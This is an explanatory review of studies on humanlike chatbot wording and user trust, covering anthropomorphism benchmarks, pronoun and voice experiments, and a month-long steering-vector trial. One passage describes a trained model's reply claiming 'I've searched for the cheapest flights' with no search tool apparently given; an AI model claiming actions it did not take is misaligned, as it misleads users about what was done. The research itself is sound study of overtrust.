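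The raters may have been judging something other than tone. In one pair, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected reply is "No problem, I can help you with that!", and the preferred one explains several ways to do it. Anyone who wanted an answer would choose the second, regardless of tone. UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets, records an AI's preferences instead of people's. Earlier research cited by Cheng and colleagues found that people's preferences about humanlike chatbots were mixed.

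Cheng and colleagues also developed DumT, a training method that lowers the HumT score. They selected 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply was also the less humanlike one, and used them to train Meta's Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. For comparison, they trained a second copy on randomly chosen preference pairs. The DumT-trained model's replies scored lower on HumT than those of both the original model and the second copy.

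On RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two replies, DumT scored 70%, compared with 65% for the original and 68% for the second copy. But some of this gain may come from style. In one set of mathematics questions, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model could score higher by favouring replies without "I", even if it were no better at mathematics. DumT also did much worse than the original on some tests. On one set of easy chat questions, it scored 12%, compared with 91% for the original and 22% for the second copy.

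The researchers then asked 492 people to compare replies from DumT and the original model, using prompts for which DumT's reply was clearly less humanlike. Participants preferred DumT on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants wanted the friendlier version. One objected that AI doesn't feel things, writing "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry".

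One of the published examples shows that a reply with a less humanlike tone can still claim an action the model may not have taken. A user asks for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna. The original model's reply includes pleasantries and a promise to use a flight search engine. DumT's reply drops the pleasantries and begins "I've searched for the cheapest flights", followed by dates and prices. Cheng and colleagues don't describe giving either model a search tool. The participant preferred DumT's reply because it was less wordy, but its claim to have searched is the part most likely to mislead someone about the prices.

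### AnthroBench, a test based on conversations

HumT scores one reply at a time, but people usually talk to a chatbot for several turns. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test for 14 humanlike behaviours in longer conversations.

| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns |
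| Inner states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Claims to have a body | Physical form, movement, sensory experience |
| Relationship-building | Empathy, validation, relatability, explicit mention of a friendship or romance with the user |

The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" They had a model adapt each question to eight situations, including planning a trip and coping with burnout, which gave 960 openings. Another model played the user and continued each conversation for five turns. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large this way and collected 4,800 messages from each.

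A program counted the pronouns. For the other 13 behaviours, the researchers gave three "judge" models each message, a definition of the behaviour and examples of messages that don't show it. They collected three yes-or-no answers from each model and took the most frequent one. They recorded the behaviour as present if that answer was yes for at least two models.

To check the judges, 37 professional raters labelled 924 exchanges. The judges agreed with the raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other, but agreement was low for some behaviours. Pairs of raters agreed about empathy only 56% of the time, when two people answering at random would agree at least half the time. The judges' precision, which reflects how often their labels matched the majority of raters, was 0.64 for empathy and 0.96 for claims of personal relationships, such as having a sister. AnthroBench is therefore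 better at detecting these claims than empathy.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that relationship-building was the most common category of humanlike behaviour in all four chatbots. Only validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions) and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every chatbot's messages. Humanlike behaviours were most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. The researchers suggest that the chatbots are alike because developers use similar post-training, which discourages stories about a childhood but encourages friendliness. *HeartBench* (2025), a test that treats humanlike conversation as a goal, reports that most models have mastered the first person but still do poorly on humour and curiosity.

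For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first turn. A single-question test would have missed those later appearances, but the result doesn't show that chatbots become more humanlike as a conversation goes on. Four of the five turns come after the first, so a rare behaviour will usually first appear in one of them. If a behaviour had a 10% chance of appearing in each message, about 76% of its first appearances would come after the first turn.

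Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a message was more likely to be humanlike if the previous one was. The model may be continuing a pattern set by the first message, or some topics, such as childhood memories, may lead to humanlike wording throughout a conversation.

A more recent experiment separates these explanations better. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave four models equally personal messages after conversations in which a simulated user had revealed more or less about themselves. The earlier conversation made a detectable difference in 119 of 832 comparisons, or 14%. In one case, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks, then discussed schedules and portfolio requirements. Several turns later, the user mentioned looking for a project document, and the model advised them on what to do if the search caused another attack. So what a user has said earlier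 can change a model's manner, though usually not by enough to detect.

Kwok and colleagues also applied AnthroBench's definitions to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and to people giving emotional support in an existing set of conversations. All eight models showed more empathy and validation than the people did. The conversations and judges differed from those in the original test, so the results can't show whether chatbots have become more or less humanlike since 2024. But they suggest that the friendly, affirming manner of the 2024 models is still common.

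### Whether readers notice the difference

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours they count make a chatbot seem more human to the people using it, because a score for a text doesn't measure what its readers believe or do.

The study's 1,101 adult participants, whose average age was 36, talked to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes about one of the eight situations. All of them knew that it was an AI. For 565 participants, chosen at random, the model had instructions to show the 14 behaviours often. It was to use "I", claim to be sentient and have a body, express empathy, and agree if a user invited it for a run. For the other 536, the instructions prohibited all of this. Participants then rated the chatbot on four scales from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most humanlike.

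| Scale | Average, many humanlike behaviours | Average, few humanlike behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Fake to natural | 4.20 | 3.71 |
| Artificial to lifelike | 3.97 | 3.06 |
| Machine-like to human-like | 3.99 | 3.01 |
| Unconscious to conscious | 3.83 | 3.23 |
| All four | 4.00 | 3.25 |

The difference of three-quarters of a point is substantial. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who used the more humanlike version would give the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. But the plainer version still averaged slightly above the middle of the scale, so a chatbot that avoids "I" and offers no sympathy can seem fairly human, perhaps because it answers fluently.

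Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph. The researchers scored these descriptions with AnthroScore, which uses a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". At the median, the human pronouns were about four times as likely as "it" in the first group and three times as likely in the second. The evidence for this difference was weaker than for the difference in ratings (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001).

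The experiment supports AnthroBench as a measure of how human a chatbot will seem, at least when the difference between chatbots is extreme. It can't show how much the word "I" contributed, because the instructions changed all 14 behaviours at once. The humanlike version also agreed to go running, which few companies would allow in a chatbot they released. The plainer version could tell users that it was just a language model, which alone may have lowered its ratings. The researchers didn't ask participants to rate their trust in the chatbot or test whether they accepted more of its wrong answers.

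## Experiments that change the wording of an answer

To measure how "I" affects trust, a researcher has to change the pronoun and keep the rest of the answer the same. Several teams have kept the information in an answer fixed and varied how the chatbot presents it, some by changing a single word and others by rewriting the chatbot's whole style.

### "I found" and "the system found"

In 2024, Cohn and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of the first-person pronoun, with 2,165 American adults aged 18 to 90. Each participant put 20 questions to what looked like a language model, though the researchers had chosen the questions and written the answers in advance. Four questions covered each of five topics: medication, common health problems, changing career, travel and cooking. On medication, participants asked about the dose of Levaquin, the side effects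 of Corgard, whether to take Topamax with Tylenol, and the price of Relenza.

Participants clicked a button marked "Ask", saw three dots for a second and a half, and then read the answer in a speech bubble. Every answer began "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half, and the rest of the answer was identical. The researchers also split each half into people who only read the answers and people who also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud, which made four groups of about 540.

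The pronoun had no detectable effect on how human the system seemed or how trustworthy participants found it overall. It also did not change their average ratings of accuracy and risk, or whether they said they would check an answer elsewhere.

The word "I" did seem to affect ratings for two of the topics, in opposite directions. When the system used it, participants rated medication answers as more accurate and thought a wrong one would be less risky. They rated career answers as less accurate and thought a wrong one would be riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert when it gave detailed facts about drugs, but made its career information sound like an opinion.

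These effects are small. Based on the published model, using "I" raised a typical participant's chance of rating a medication answer "completely accurate" from about 27.5% to 29.5%, and lowered it for a career answer from about 45% to 43%.

These effects are also less certain than the published p-values suggest. A standard error measures how far chance is likely to move an estimate from the truth. In the accuracy model, the standard error is 0.0045 for the effect of "I" on medication answers but 0.02 for its effect on health answers, even though every participant answered four questions on each topic. In the risk model, the equivalent standard errors are all 0.02. If 0.02 is right for accuracy too, the medication effect is about two and a half standard errors from zero instead of more than ten, and the career effect is about two. Effects of that size appear by chance fairly often when researchers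 test several topics and ratings.

The risk ratings are hard to interpret for another reason. Participants were asked how risky it would be "if the system got this information wrong", but the harm from a wrong dose doesn't depend on the pronoun. They may have been answering a vaguer question about how worried they felt.

The lack of an overall effect isn't surprising, because the two versions differed in only one phrase of a short preamble. Participants saw the preamble 20 times and, as Cohn and colleagues point out, may have learned to skip it. In both versions, something also "found" the answer. Neither version included a feeling or a claim to have checked anything, so we can't tell from this result what would happen if a chatbot wrote "I was worried about the dose".

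The experiment is equally weak support for the claim that "I" makes people trust chatbots, although its design advice could suggest otherwise. Cohn and colleagues write that people believe information is "more accurate and less risky when presented with anthropomorphic cues", and recommend that designers consider alternatives to "I". Their results for the voice support the part about accuracy but not the part about risk. Their results for the pronoun support the statement only for medication, and the career results point the other way.

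### Adding a voice

The voice had a more consistent effect. Participants who heard it gave the system a higher anthropomorphism score, the sum of five ratings on scales such as machine-like to human-like and unconscious to conscious. The difference was about 0.7 points on a scale from 5 to 25, or a sixth of a standard deviation. They also rated the answers as more accurate. The statistical model implies that the voice raised a typical participant's chance of choosing "completely accurate" from about 33% to 38%. The standard error for this effect also looks too small, but the effect would still be about three standard errors from zero with a more plausible one.

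But the voice didn't make participants rate the system as more trustworthy overall, or make them less likely to say they would check its answers. The voice's effect on accuracy ratings was only about half as large for medication as on average. So people who heard the voice thought somewhat better of the answers, but showed no sign that they would rely on them more.

Cohn and colleagues suggest that the voice had more effect than the pronoun because it lasted for the whole answer, which made it harder to ignore. The voice may also have worked without making the system seem human. People who hear an answer while reading it may take it in more easily or spend longer on it, and either could make it more convincing. Testing an obviously robotic voice would help separate these explanations, but the experiment used only one voice, which sounded fairly natural.

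In most earlier studies, voices raised trust. Cohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which people "drove" an autonomous car. They trusted the car more and saw it as more human when it was named Iris and spoke in a recorded human voice. The name and the voice came together, so either could have caused the effect. In another experiment, participants invested more money in a system with a standard southern English accent than in ones with Liverpool or Birmingham accents, but only when the system was paying good returns. This experiment compared only systems with voices. It shows that the type of voice can matter, and that its effect can depend on how well the system performs.

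Surveys can't separate the effect of a voice from the preferences of the people who use it. University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users. Those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it. The researchers conclude that humanlike design lowers perceived risk by making assistants more enjoyable. The same pattern could arise if people who like their assistants describe them more favorably in every respect.

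In 2026, Cohn and colleagues published an analysis that compared generations, using the same combination of pronouns and voice. Among adults aged 18 to 78, the results also matched the earlier study: the voice raised anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy, while "I" had no overall effect. The two studies may share participants, so the second is weaker confirmation than a study with new participants would be.

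Its new finding is that the youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, saw the system as less human and less competent than older generations did, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. The analysis found no sign that the effects of the voice or the pronoun varied by generation, even though the youngest group grew up with talking machines. Younger people seem to have started with less trust and responded to the voice much as everyone else did. Baby boomers would be more likely to check information about medication and health, and the youngest group would be more likely to check information about cooking.

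### A humanlike chatbot in an emergency

*Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, by Kellij and Kerstholt, changed a chatbot's style throughout a conversation and found no effect on trust. This is some evidence against the explanation that "I" has a weak effect because it is only a single word.

Their 606 participants, recruited from a Dutch online panel, had an average age of 51. Each watched a video of just under two minutes in which a first responder questions a chatbot about a building fire. The chatbot wrote in either a humanlike or a machine-like style. The researchers also varied what participants knew about the chatbot's reliability. One group received no information, another read that the chatbot was about 75% correct, and a third read the same and saw colours that marked the more and less certain parts of each answer. Participants imagined themselves as the first responder and said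 how likely they were to send a team in, wait for help or do nothing. They also answered 11 questions about their trust in the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Information about reliability | Average trust, humanlike style | Average trust, machine-like style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.94 |
| About 75% correct | 4.73 | 4.71 |
| About 75% correct, with colours | 4.81 | 4.77 |

The difference between the styles was never more than 0.04 points. A rough calculation from the published averages gives an overall difference of 0.03, give or take 0.17, so the experiment rules out a large effect of these two styles but not a small one. The style also had no clear effect on what participants said they would do.

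The humanlike style may not have been very humanlike. Participants rated it 3.09 out of 5 for human likeness, compared with 2.86 for the machine-like style. This 0.23-point difference is less than a third of what Ibrahim and colleagues produced, although the two teams used somewhat different scales. Participants also watched someone else's conversation, which Kellij and Kerstholt suggest weakened the style's effect.

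Participants trusted the chatbot slightly less when they had read that it was about 75% correct than when they had read nothing about its reliability. This may be a real effect of telling people that a system makes mistakes, but it is uncertain because the reported statistics are inconsistent. The paper gives a p-value of 0.072 for the reliability information as a whole, but the F statistic printed next to it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.044. One of the two reported figures must be wrong, and only the second p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

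Participants also remembered slightly more from the machine-like version, with an average memory score of 5.4 compared with 5.2. The humanlike chatbot used more words to give the same information, which may have made the facts harder to pick out. Differences in length are a common problem in experiments on wording, because it is difficult to make a text friendlier without making it longer.

### A chatty assistant with false health advice

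In an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and Shyam Sundar of Penn State, a chattier style raised trust even though the chatbot gave people false information. Liao and Sundar report the experiment in *Chat but Verify*. It had 477 participants and was preregistered, meaning that they recorded their plan before collecting the data. Participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a set of examples and received a reply containing misinformation. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

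A Russian newspaper article, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), describes the two versions in more detail. The chatty one greeted participants, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing them. The plainer version did none of this. The experiment therefore tested several cues together, and some of them, such as the typing effect, aren't wording.

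Participants who used the chatty version of the assistant trusted it more and found its false information more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative half of the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't detect emotions. The chatty style weakened this assumption, and participants who held it less strongly trusted the assistant more. The style didn't make the assistant seem more accurate or objective.

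If that is right, people believed the assistant more because it seemed less like a machine, not because they thought it knew more. That is a poor reason to accept a claim about cancer treatment, since an ability to detect emotions has no bearing on whether ginger works better than chemotherapy. People may, however, expect a good health adviser to have both medical knowledge and sympathy.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the style mattered, because the experiment randomized which version each participant saw but not how strongly they held the assumption about machines. People who liked the assistant for some other reason might have rated it as both less mechanical and more trustworthy.

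Liao told McVerry that people trust a claim like the one about ginger more when a very conversational AI makes it. This compares the two versions, so it doesn't show that most people believed the claim. Belief could have been low in both groups but higher in the group given the conversational version.

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a way to verify the information would reduce misplaced trust. They assigned participants to one of four options:

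- **No verification.** Participants had no way to check the information.
- **A cue.** Participants saw a sign related to checking but couldn't act on it. McVerry describes it as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and Век as a verification button that didn't work.
- **A required check.** Participants had to click a button to verify the information before they could continue.
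- **An optional check.** Participants could click the button or skip it.

The cue made almost no difference, and only people who clicked to verify became more sceptical. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to click, 61 did.

People who choose to check may already have doubts, so the optional group alone couldn't show that checking changed anyone's mind. The required check is better evidence because everyone in that group had to click, suspicious or not. But all the information participants could verify was false, so checking could only reveal errors. We don't know whether the same button would have increased trust in a correct answer, as a useful check should.

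### Expressing doubt in the first person

In one experiment, first-person wording lowered trust. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions. Some answered without AI, while others saw answers from a fictional search engine that used a language model. These answers either expressed no uncertainty, expressed it in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), or expressed it impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

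The first-person version lowered participants' confidence in the system. It also made them less likely to agree with its answers and more likely to get the questions right. Accuracy seems to have improved because participants accepted fewer wrong answers, though some still accepted them. The impersonal version had similar but weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant.

This doesn't quite show that the pronoun made the difference, because one effect can reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it even when the two differ little. We would need to compare the two wordings directly to be sure.

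The phrases also differ in meaning. "It's not clear" could mean that doctors themselves disagree, in which case looking elsewhere may not help much. "I'm not sure" means only that this source is unsure, which is a good reason to try another. A reader could respond to that difference without supposing that the system feels doubt.

The result is still a reason for designers to keep "I'm not sure". However, such a phrase helps people only if the system expresses doubt mostly when it is wrong. If a chatbot attached the phrase to every answer, readers could not use it to decide which answers to reject.

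Participants in this experiment were free to look things up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) point out in *The Decision to Verify* that searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with AI help still did worse overall than people without it. Yazan and colleagues criticise the experiment for relying on participants' own reports of whether they had looked anything up. They designed a follow-up that recorded this automatically.

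In one experiment, 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot with either a warm or a neutral style. The chatbot gave correct answers to three questions, chosen at random, and wrong answers to the other three. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, it answered either the Champawat tigress, which is correct, or the *Anopheles* mosquito. A browser extension recorded every web page participants visited.

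Yazan and colleagues found that participants agreed more with a warm chatbot's wrong answers than with a neutral one's. Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Some checked regardless of the question, and others never checked. Those who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not.

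Participants had little at stake, since they earned ten pence for each trivia question they answered. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer about a tigress might be more careful about a prescription. But the experiment recorded which answers people chose, which is more direct evidence of overtrust than a rating of how accurate an answer seems.

### Why the results differ

Across these experiments, humanlike presentation had effects in both directions, and sometimes none that the researchers could detect.

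| Experiment | What changed | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues | "I" or "the system" | Rating 20 scripted answers | No overall effect; tiny, opposite effects for medication and careers |
| Cohn and colleagues | Text with or without a voice | The same | Higher ratings of accuracy, but not of overall trustworthiness |
| Kellij and Kerstholt | Humanlike or machine-like style | Watching a video about a fire | No detectable effect on trust |
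| Liao and Sundar | Chatty or plain assistant | Judging false health information | More trust in the chatty assistant |
| Kim and colleagues | Doubt in the first person, impersonal doubt or none | Answering medical questions | Less agreement and better accuracy with first-person doubt |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm or neutral style | Answering trivia questions | More agreement with the warm chatbot's wrong answers |

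The strength of the cue explains part of the pattern. A pronoun in a repeated preamble had almost no effect, and nor did a style that participants barely recognised as more humanlike. A voice sustained throughout the answer had more effect, as did a combination of small talk, memory and simulated typing. But "I'm not sure" is only a few words long and still changed which answers people accepted. This may be because it gave them a reason to doubt the answer, whereas "Here's what I found" gives no reason to believe or doubt it.

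The seriousness of a possible mistake explains less than we might expect about when "I" affects readers. In the first experiment, the pronoun had no detectable effect on participants' ratings of health answers, although they thought mistakes about health were nearly as risky as mistakes about medication. If the effect depended only on how serious a mistake would be, it should have appeared for both kinds of question. The fire scenario involved a threat to life, but the people in danger were fictional.

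Scripts may also explain some weak effects. They let researchers keep the facts identical, but participants have little reason to care about answers to questions they didn't write. The effects might be stronger in live conversations about something that matters to the user, though one experiment suggests that tone doesn't always matter there either. In PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, people discussed their conspiracy beliefs with an AI in a two-round conversation. Their beliefs weakened, but a more humanlike tone made no measurable difference to how much. The AI was giving people arguments, so they may have had less need to rely on their impression of the speaker than someone asking about an unfamiliar drug, who often has little else to judge by.

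The choice of measure matters most for deciding whether humanlike wording causes overtrust. Cohn and colleagues didn't vary whether the answers were right, so a higher accuracy rating in their experiment could be a mistake or an improvement. Liao and Sundar used false information, so the extra trust they found was misplaced, but their experiment can't show whether the chatty style also helped people to accept true information. Kim and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues included both right and wrong answers and recorded which ones participants chose. In both experiments, the wording changed how often people went along with a wrong answer, but neither isolated the effect of sounding human, because "I'm not sure" also gives information about the answer and a warm style changes far more than a pronoun.

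## Experiments and long-term studies with real conversations

Some researchers let participants talk freely with a working chatbot, instead of giving them scripted answers, and vary how the chatbot behaves. Each participant then sees different text, so the researchers have to compare groups of conversations, and they need hundreds of people to detect small effects.

### What people notice in a conversation

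*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in the late summer of 2024, in a national language of their country. The researchers told the model to be friendly and keep to everyday subjects, such as favourite foods and funny cooking stories. After four or five minutes, participants rated it for ten qualities on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as attributing the quality to the chatbot.

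By that count, 90% of participants found the chatbot intelligent, 78% empathetic, 75% conscious and about 68% humanlike. Participants also explained in their own words what had made them feel they were, or weren't, talking to a human. They mentioned the flow of the conversation most often (32.1%), followed by how well the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%), how fast it replied (22.5%) and how authentic it seemed (18.4%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

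Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people anthropomorphize a chatbot mainly because of how it converses, not because they see it as a conscious being. The participants' comments don't quite show this. The researchers asked what had given the impression of a human, and people tend to answer such questions by naming something they observed. Someone asked why a neighbour seems kind will probably mention the soup she brought round, not her kindness. Participants may likewise have inferred consciousness from the flow of the conversation and mentioned only the flow.

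The 75% is also a poor estimate of how many people believe the chatbot is conscious. The word "conscious" came from the scale, and someone who had never considered the matter could choose a 4 because the chatbot had seemed alert to what they typed. The two figures suggest that many people will call a chatbot conscious when asked about it in a survey, but few think of it when they describe the conversation.

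The percentages for the comments are also rough. A Gemini model sorted all 1,100 sets of comments, and two of the researchers checked it by sorting 100 sets themselves. The two agreed poorly (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.28). Errors could easily have changed the order of the most common reasons, but only very one-sided errors could have hidden frequent mentions of consciousness.

When the researchers asked about future systems, 80% of participants said they would prefer one more humanlike than the AI they had just used. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that raters slightly preferred less humanlike replies. The kind of AI people say they want may not predict which of two replies they would pick.

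### Humanlike design and the trust game

The second experiment tested whether a more humanlike chatbot earns more trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two aspects of the chatbot independently:

- **Design.** The humanlike version had a human emoji and a local equivalent of the name Alex. It wrote informally and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral style.
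- **Sociability.** The sociable version was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's manner. The other kept to facts and the task.

This experiment randomly assigned about 600 people to each of four versions of GPT-4o. Participants rated the version that was humanlike in both design and sociability 0.386 points higher for humanlikeness, on a five-point scale, than the version that was humanlike in neither. Humanlike design alone added 0.21 points and sociability alone added 0.18, so the combined effect is about the sum of the two. Ratings of the chatbot's competence, intelligence and consciousness didn't detectably change.

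For a behavioural measure of trust, the researchers used a version of the trust game, which economists designed to study trust between people. A participant starts with 100 points, each worth 2.5 US cents, and decides how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers triple the points on the way. The chatbot then decides how many of the tripled points to return. A participant who sends *x* points and gets back *y* ends the game with:

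100 − *x* + *y*

In the instructions' example, a participant sends 40 points and keeps 60. The chatbot receives 120 and returns 60, so the participant finishes with 120 points, worth $3. If the chatbot had returned nothing, the participant would have finished with 60, so anyone who sends points is betting that the chatbot will return some.

People who had talked to the most humanlike version sent almost exactly as many points as people who had talked to the least humanlike one (p = 0.97). If the design made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 97% of the time. The average effect may not be exactly zero, but with about 600 people in each group, a rough calculation rules out one much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, which would be small.

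The game measures trust that a chatbot will return some points, which is quite different from believing what it says about a medicine. The researchers told participants that the chatbot also wanted to maximise its points and that its way of deciding was unknown. A chat about food is little help in predicting whether it will share money, and the amount people send also depends on how much they like to gamble. The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot and whether they trusted its information to be correct, and across all six countries they found no significant increase in self-reported trust either. But the participants had no wrong answers to accept or reject, so the experiment didn't test overtrust.

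Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the humanlike version didn't seem more competent. They found that people wrote more to it, but they attribute this to people matching the length of the chatbot's messages, which needn't involve a feeling of closeness.

The chatbot's instructions never let it pretend to be human, and in the first experiment they also ruled out statements such as "I have a body and emotions". Ibrahim and colleagues let their humanlike chatbot claim sentience and a body, and found a difference of 0.98 points on a similar five-point scale, more than twice the difference here. All four versions of the chatbot also ran on GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so the experiment compared a fairly humanlike chatbot with a somewhat more humanlike one, on topics where little was at stake. We can't tell from it how people would respond to "I was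 worried about you", or to a friendly manner in a conversation about chest pain.

### Differences between countries

In the first experiment, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the chatbot an average humanlikeness rating of 3.98 out of 5. People in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave it 3.29. The researchers noticed these two groups after seeing the results, so the split might be less clear in another sample. Most countries had only 100 participants.

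We also don't know what caused the gap. Japan was among the countries with lower ratings, although some scholars expect Japanese people to accept humanlike machines readily because Japanese traditions attribute spirit to objects. Humanlikeness ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with cultural distance from the United States, a published measure of how much countries' values and habits differ. With only ten countries, a correlation of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.127). People in some countries also choose the high end of rating scales more readily, whatever the question, which could account for part of the gap.

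In the second experiment, the effects of humanlike design seemed to differ by country too. Brazilians who used a more humanlike version said they trusted the chatbot more, were more eager to use it again and were more inclined to see it as a potential friend. Japanese participants answered the same three questions less favourably, but only when the chatbot had the humanlike design without the sociable manner. Perhaps a human emoji and slang seem out of place in a chatbot that otherwise keeps to the facts.

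These results are exploratory. Splitting the sample by country leaves about 100 people for each version. Six countries, three versions to compare with the least humanlike one, and six questions about trust and engagement make 108 possible comparisons. If humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five would still reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers meant to register their analysis plan before collecting data, but an upload problem prevented it. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers predicted a rise in Brazil and a fall in Japan and a new experiment found both. Until then, the results are a good reason not to assume that findings from American participants apply everywhere, but they are too weak to guide the design of a chatbot for Brazil.

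### Warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy

A chatbot that sounds human is usually friendly, sympathetic and articulate all at once. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tried to separate these qualities. They had 115 people each ask a Gemini 2.0 chatbot 18 questions, for more than 2,000 interactions in total. Each participant asked about only one topic: biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationship advice.

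For 58 participants, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level, using every combination of the two. For the other 57, they did the same with cognitive empathy (working out what someone else is feeling) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7.

| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Effect on humanlikeness | Effect on trust |
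|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear effect |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust but didn't make the chatbot seem more human. This fits Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' explanation for their trust result, since their humanlike design didn't change competence ratings. The effect on trust is also reassuring, because people should trust a chatbot less when it gives poor answers. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but didn't make people trust it more, which suggests that seeming more human doesn't always increase trust, even when the text implies that the system has feelings.

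Warmth did raise trust, unlike the sociable manner in the larger experiment. Most of the gain came between minimal and medium warmth, with little change after that, and the minimal setting may have been colder than anything GPT-4o produced in the larger experiment. Each participant also used all nine versions, which makes differences easier to notice than when a person uses only one chatbot.

The table's labels for the qualities are inexact. Raising cognitive empathy from minimal to maximal increased ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.80 points but ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31. Cognitive empathy may therefore have affected trust by making the chatbot seem more competent. Warmth also raised competence ratings, by 0.40 points. Kadambi and colleagues write that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but they found no statistically significant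 interaction between warmth and competence.

Participants who discussed personal topics found the same model more humanlike than those who discussed impersonal ones, but topic did not affect trust. In the group whose chatbot varied in warmth and competence, participants who discussed relationships or their lifestyle rated its humanlikeness 4.09 on average, while those who discussed biology or history rated it 3.32. The other group showed a similar gap.

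The participants were mostly students, with an average age of about 21. An interaction could be as short as one question and one reply. Kadambi and colleagues measured trust by asking participants about it, and didn't record whether people believed correct answers more than wrong ones.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

A few minutes of conversation can't show whether these effects fade with familiarity or grow into attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 89% finished.

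The researchers controlled how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works out what to write next. Kirk and colleagues trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, that pushes this process towards humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience. They then added a multiple of it while the model was running:

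steered state = original state + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0, the model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it strongly seeks a relationship, and at λ = −1 it becomes cold and formal. Each participant used one of five versions between these extremes. Unlike written instructions, a steering vector is hard to override by asking the chatbot to behave differently. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on a 100-point scale.

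| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

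The relationship-seeking versions changed how people felt about the chatbot much more than how useful they found it. They also changed beliefs about consciousness, which the humanlike design in the six-country experiment did not. This could be because Kirk's chatbot could claim experiences, because people used it for a month, or because it was compared with deliberately cold versions. Most participants still believed at the end that AI isn't truly conscious.

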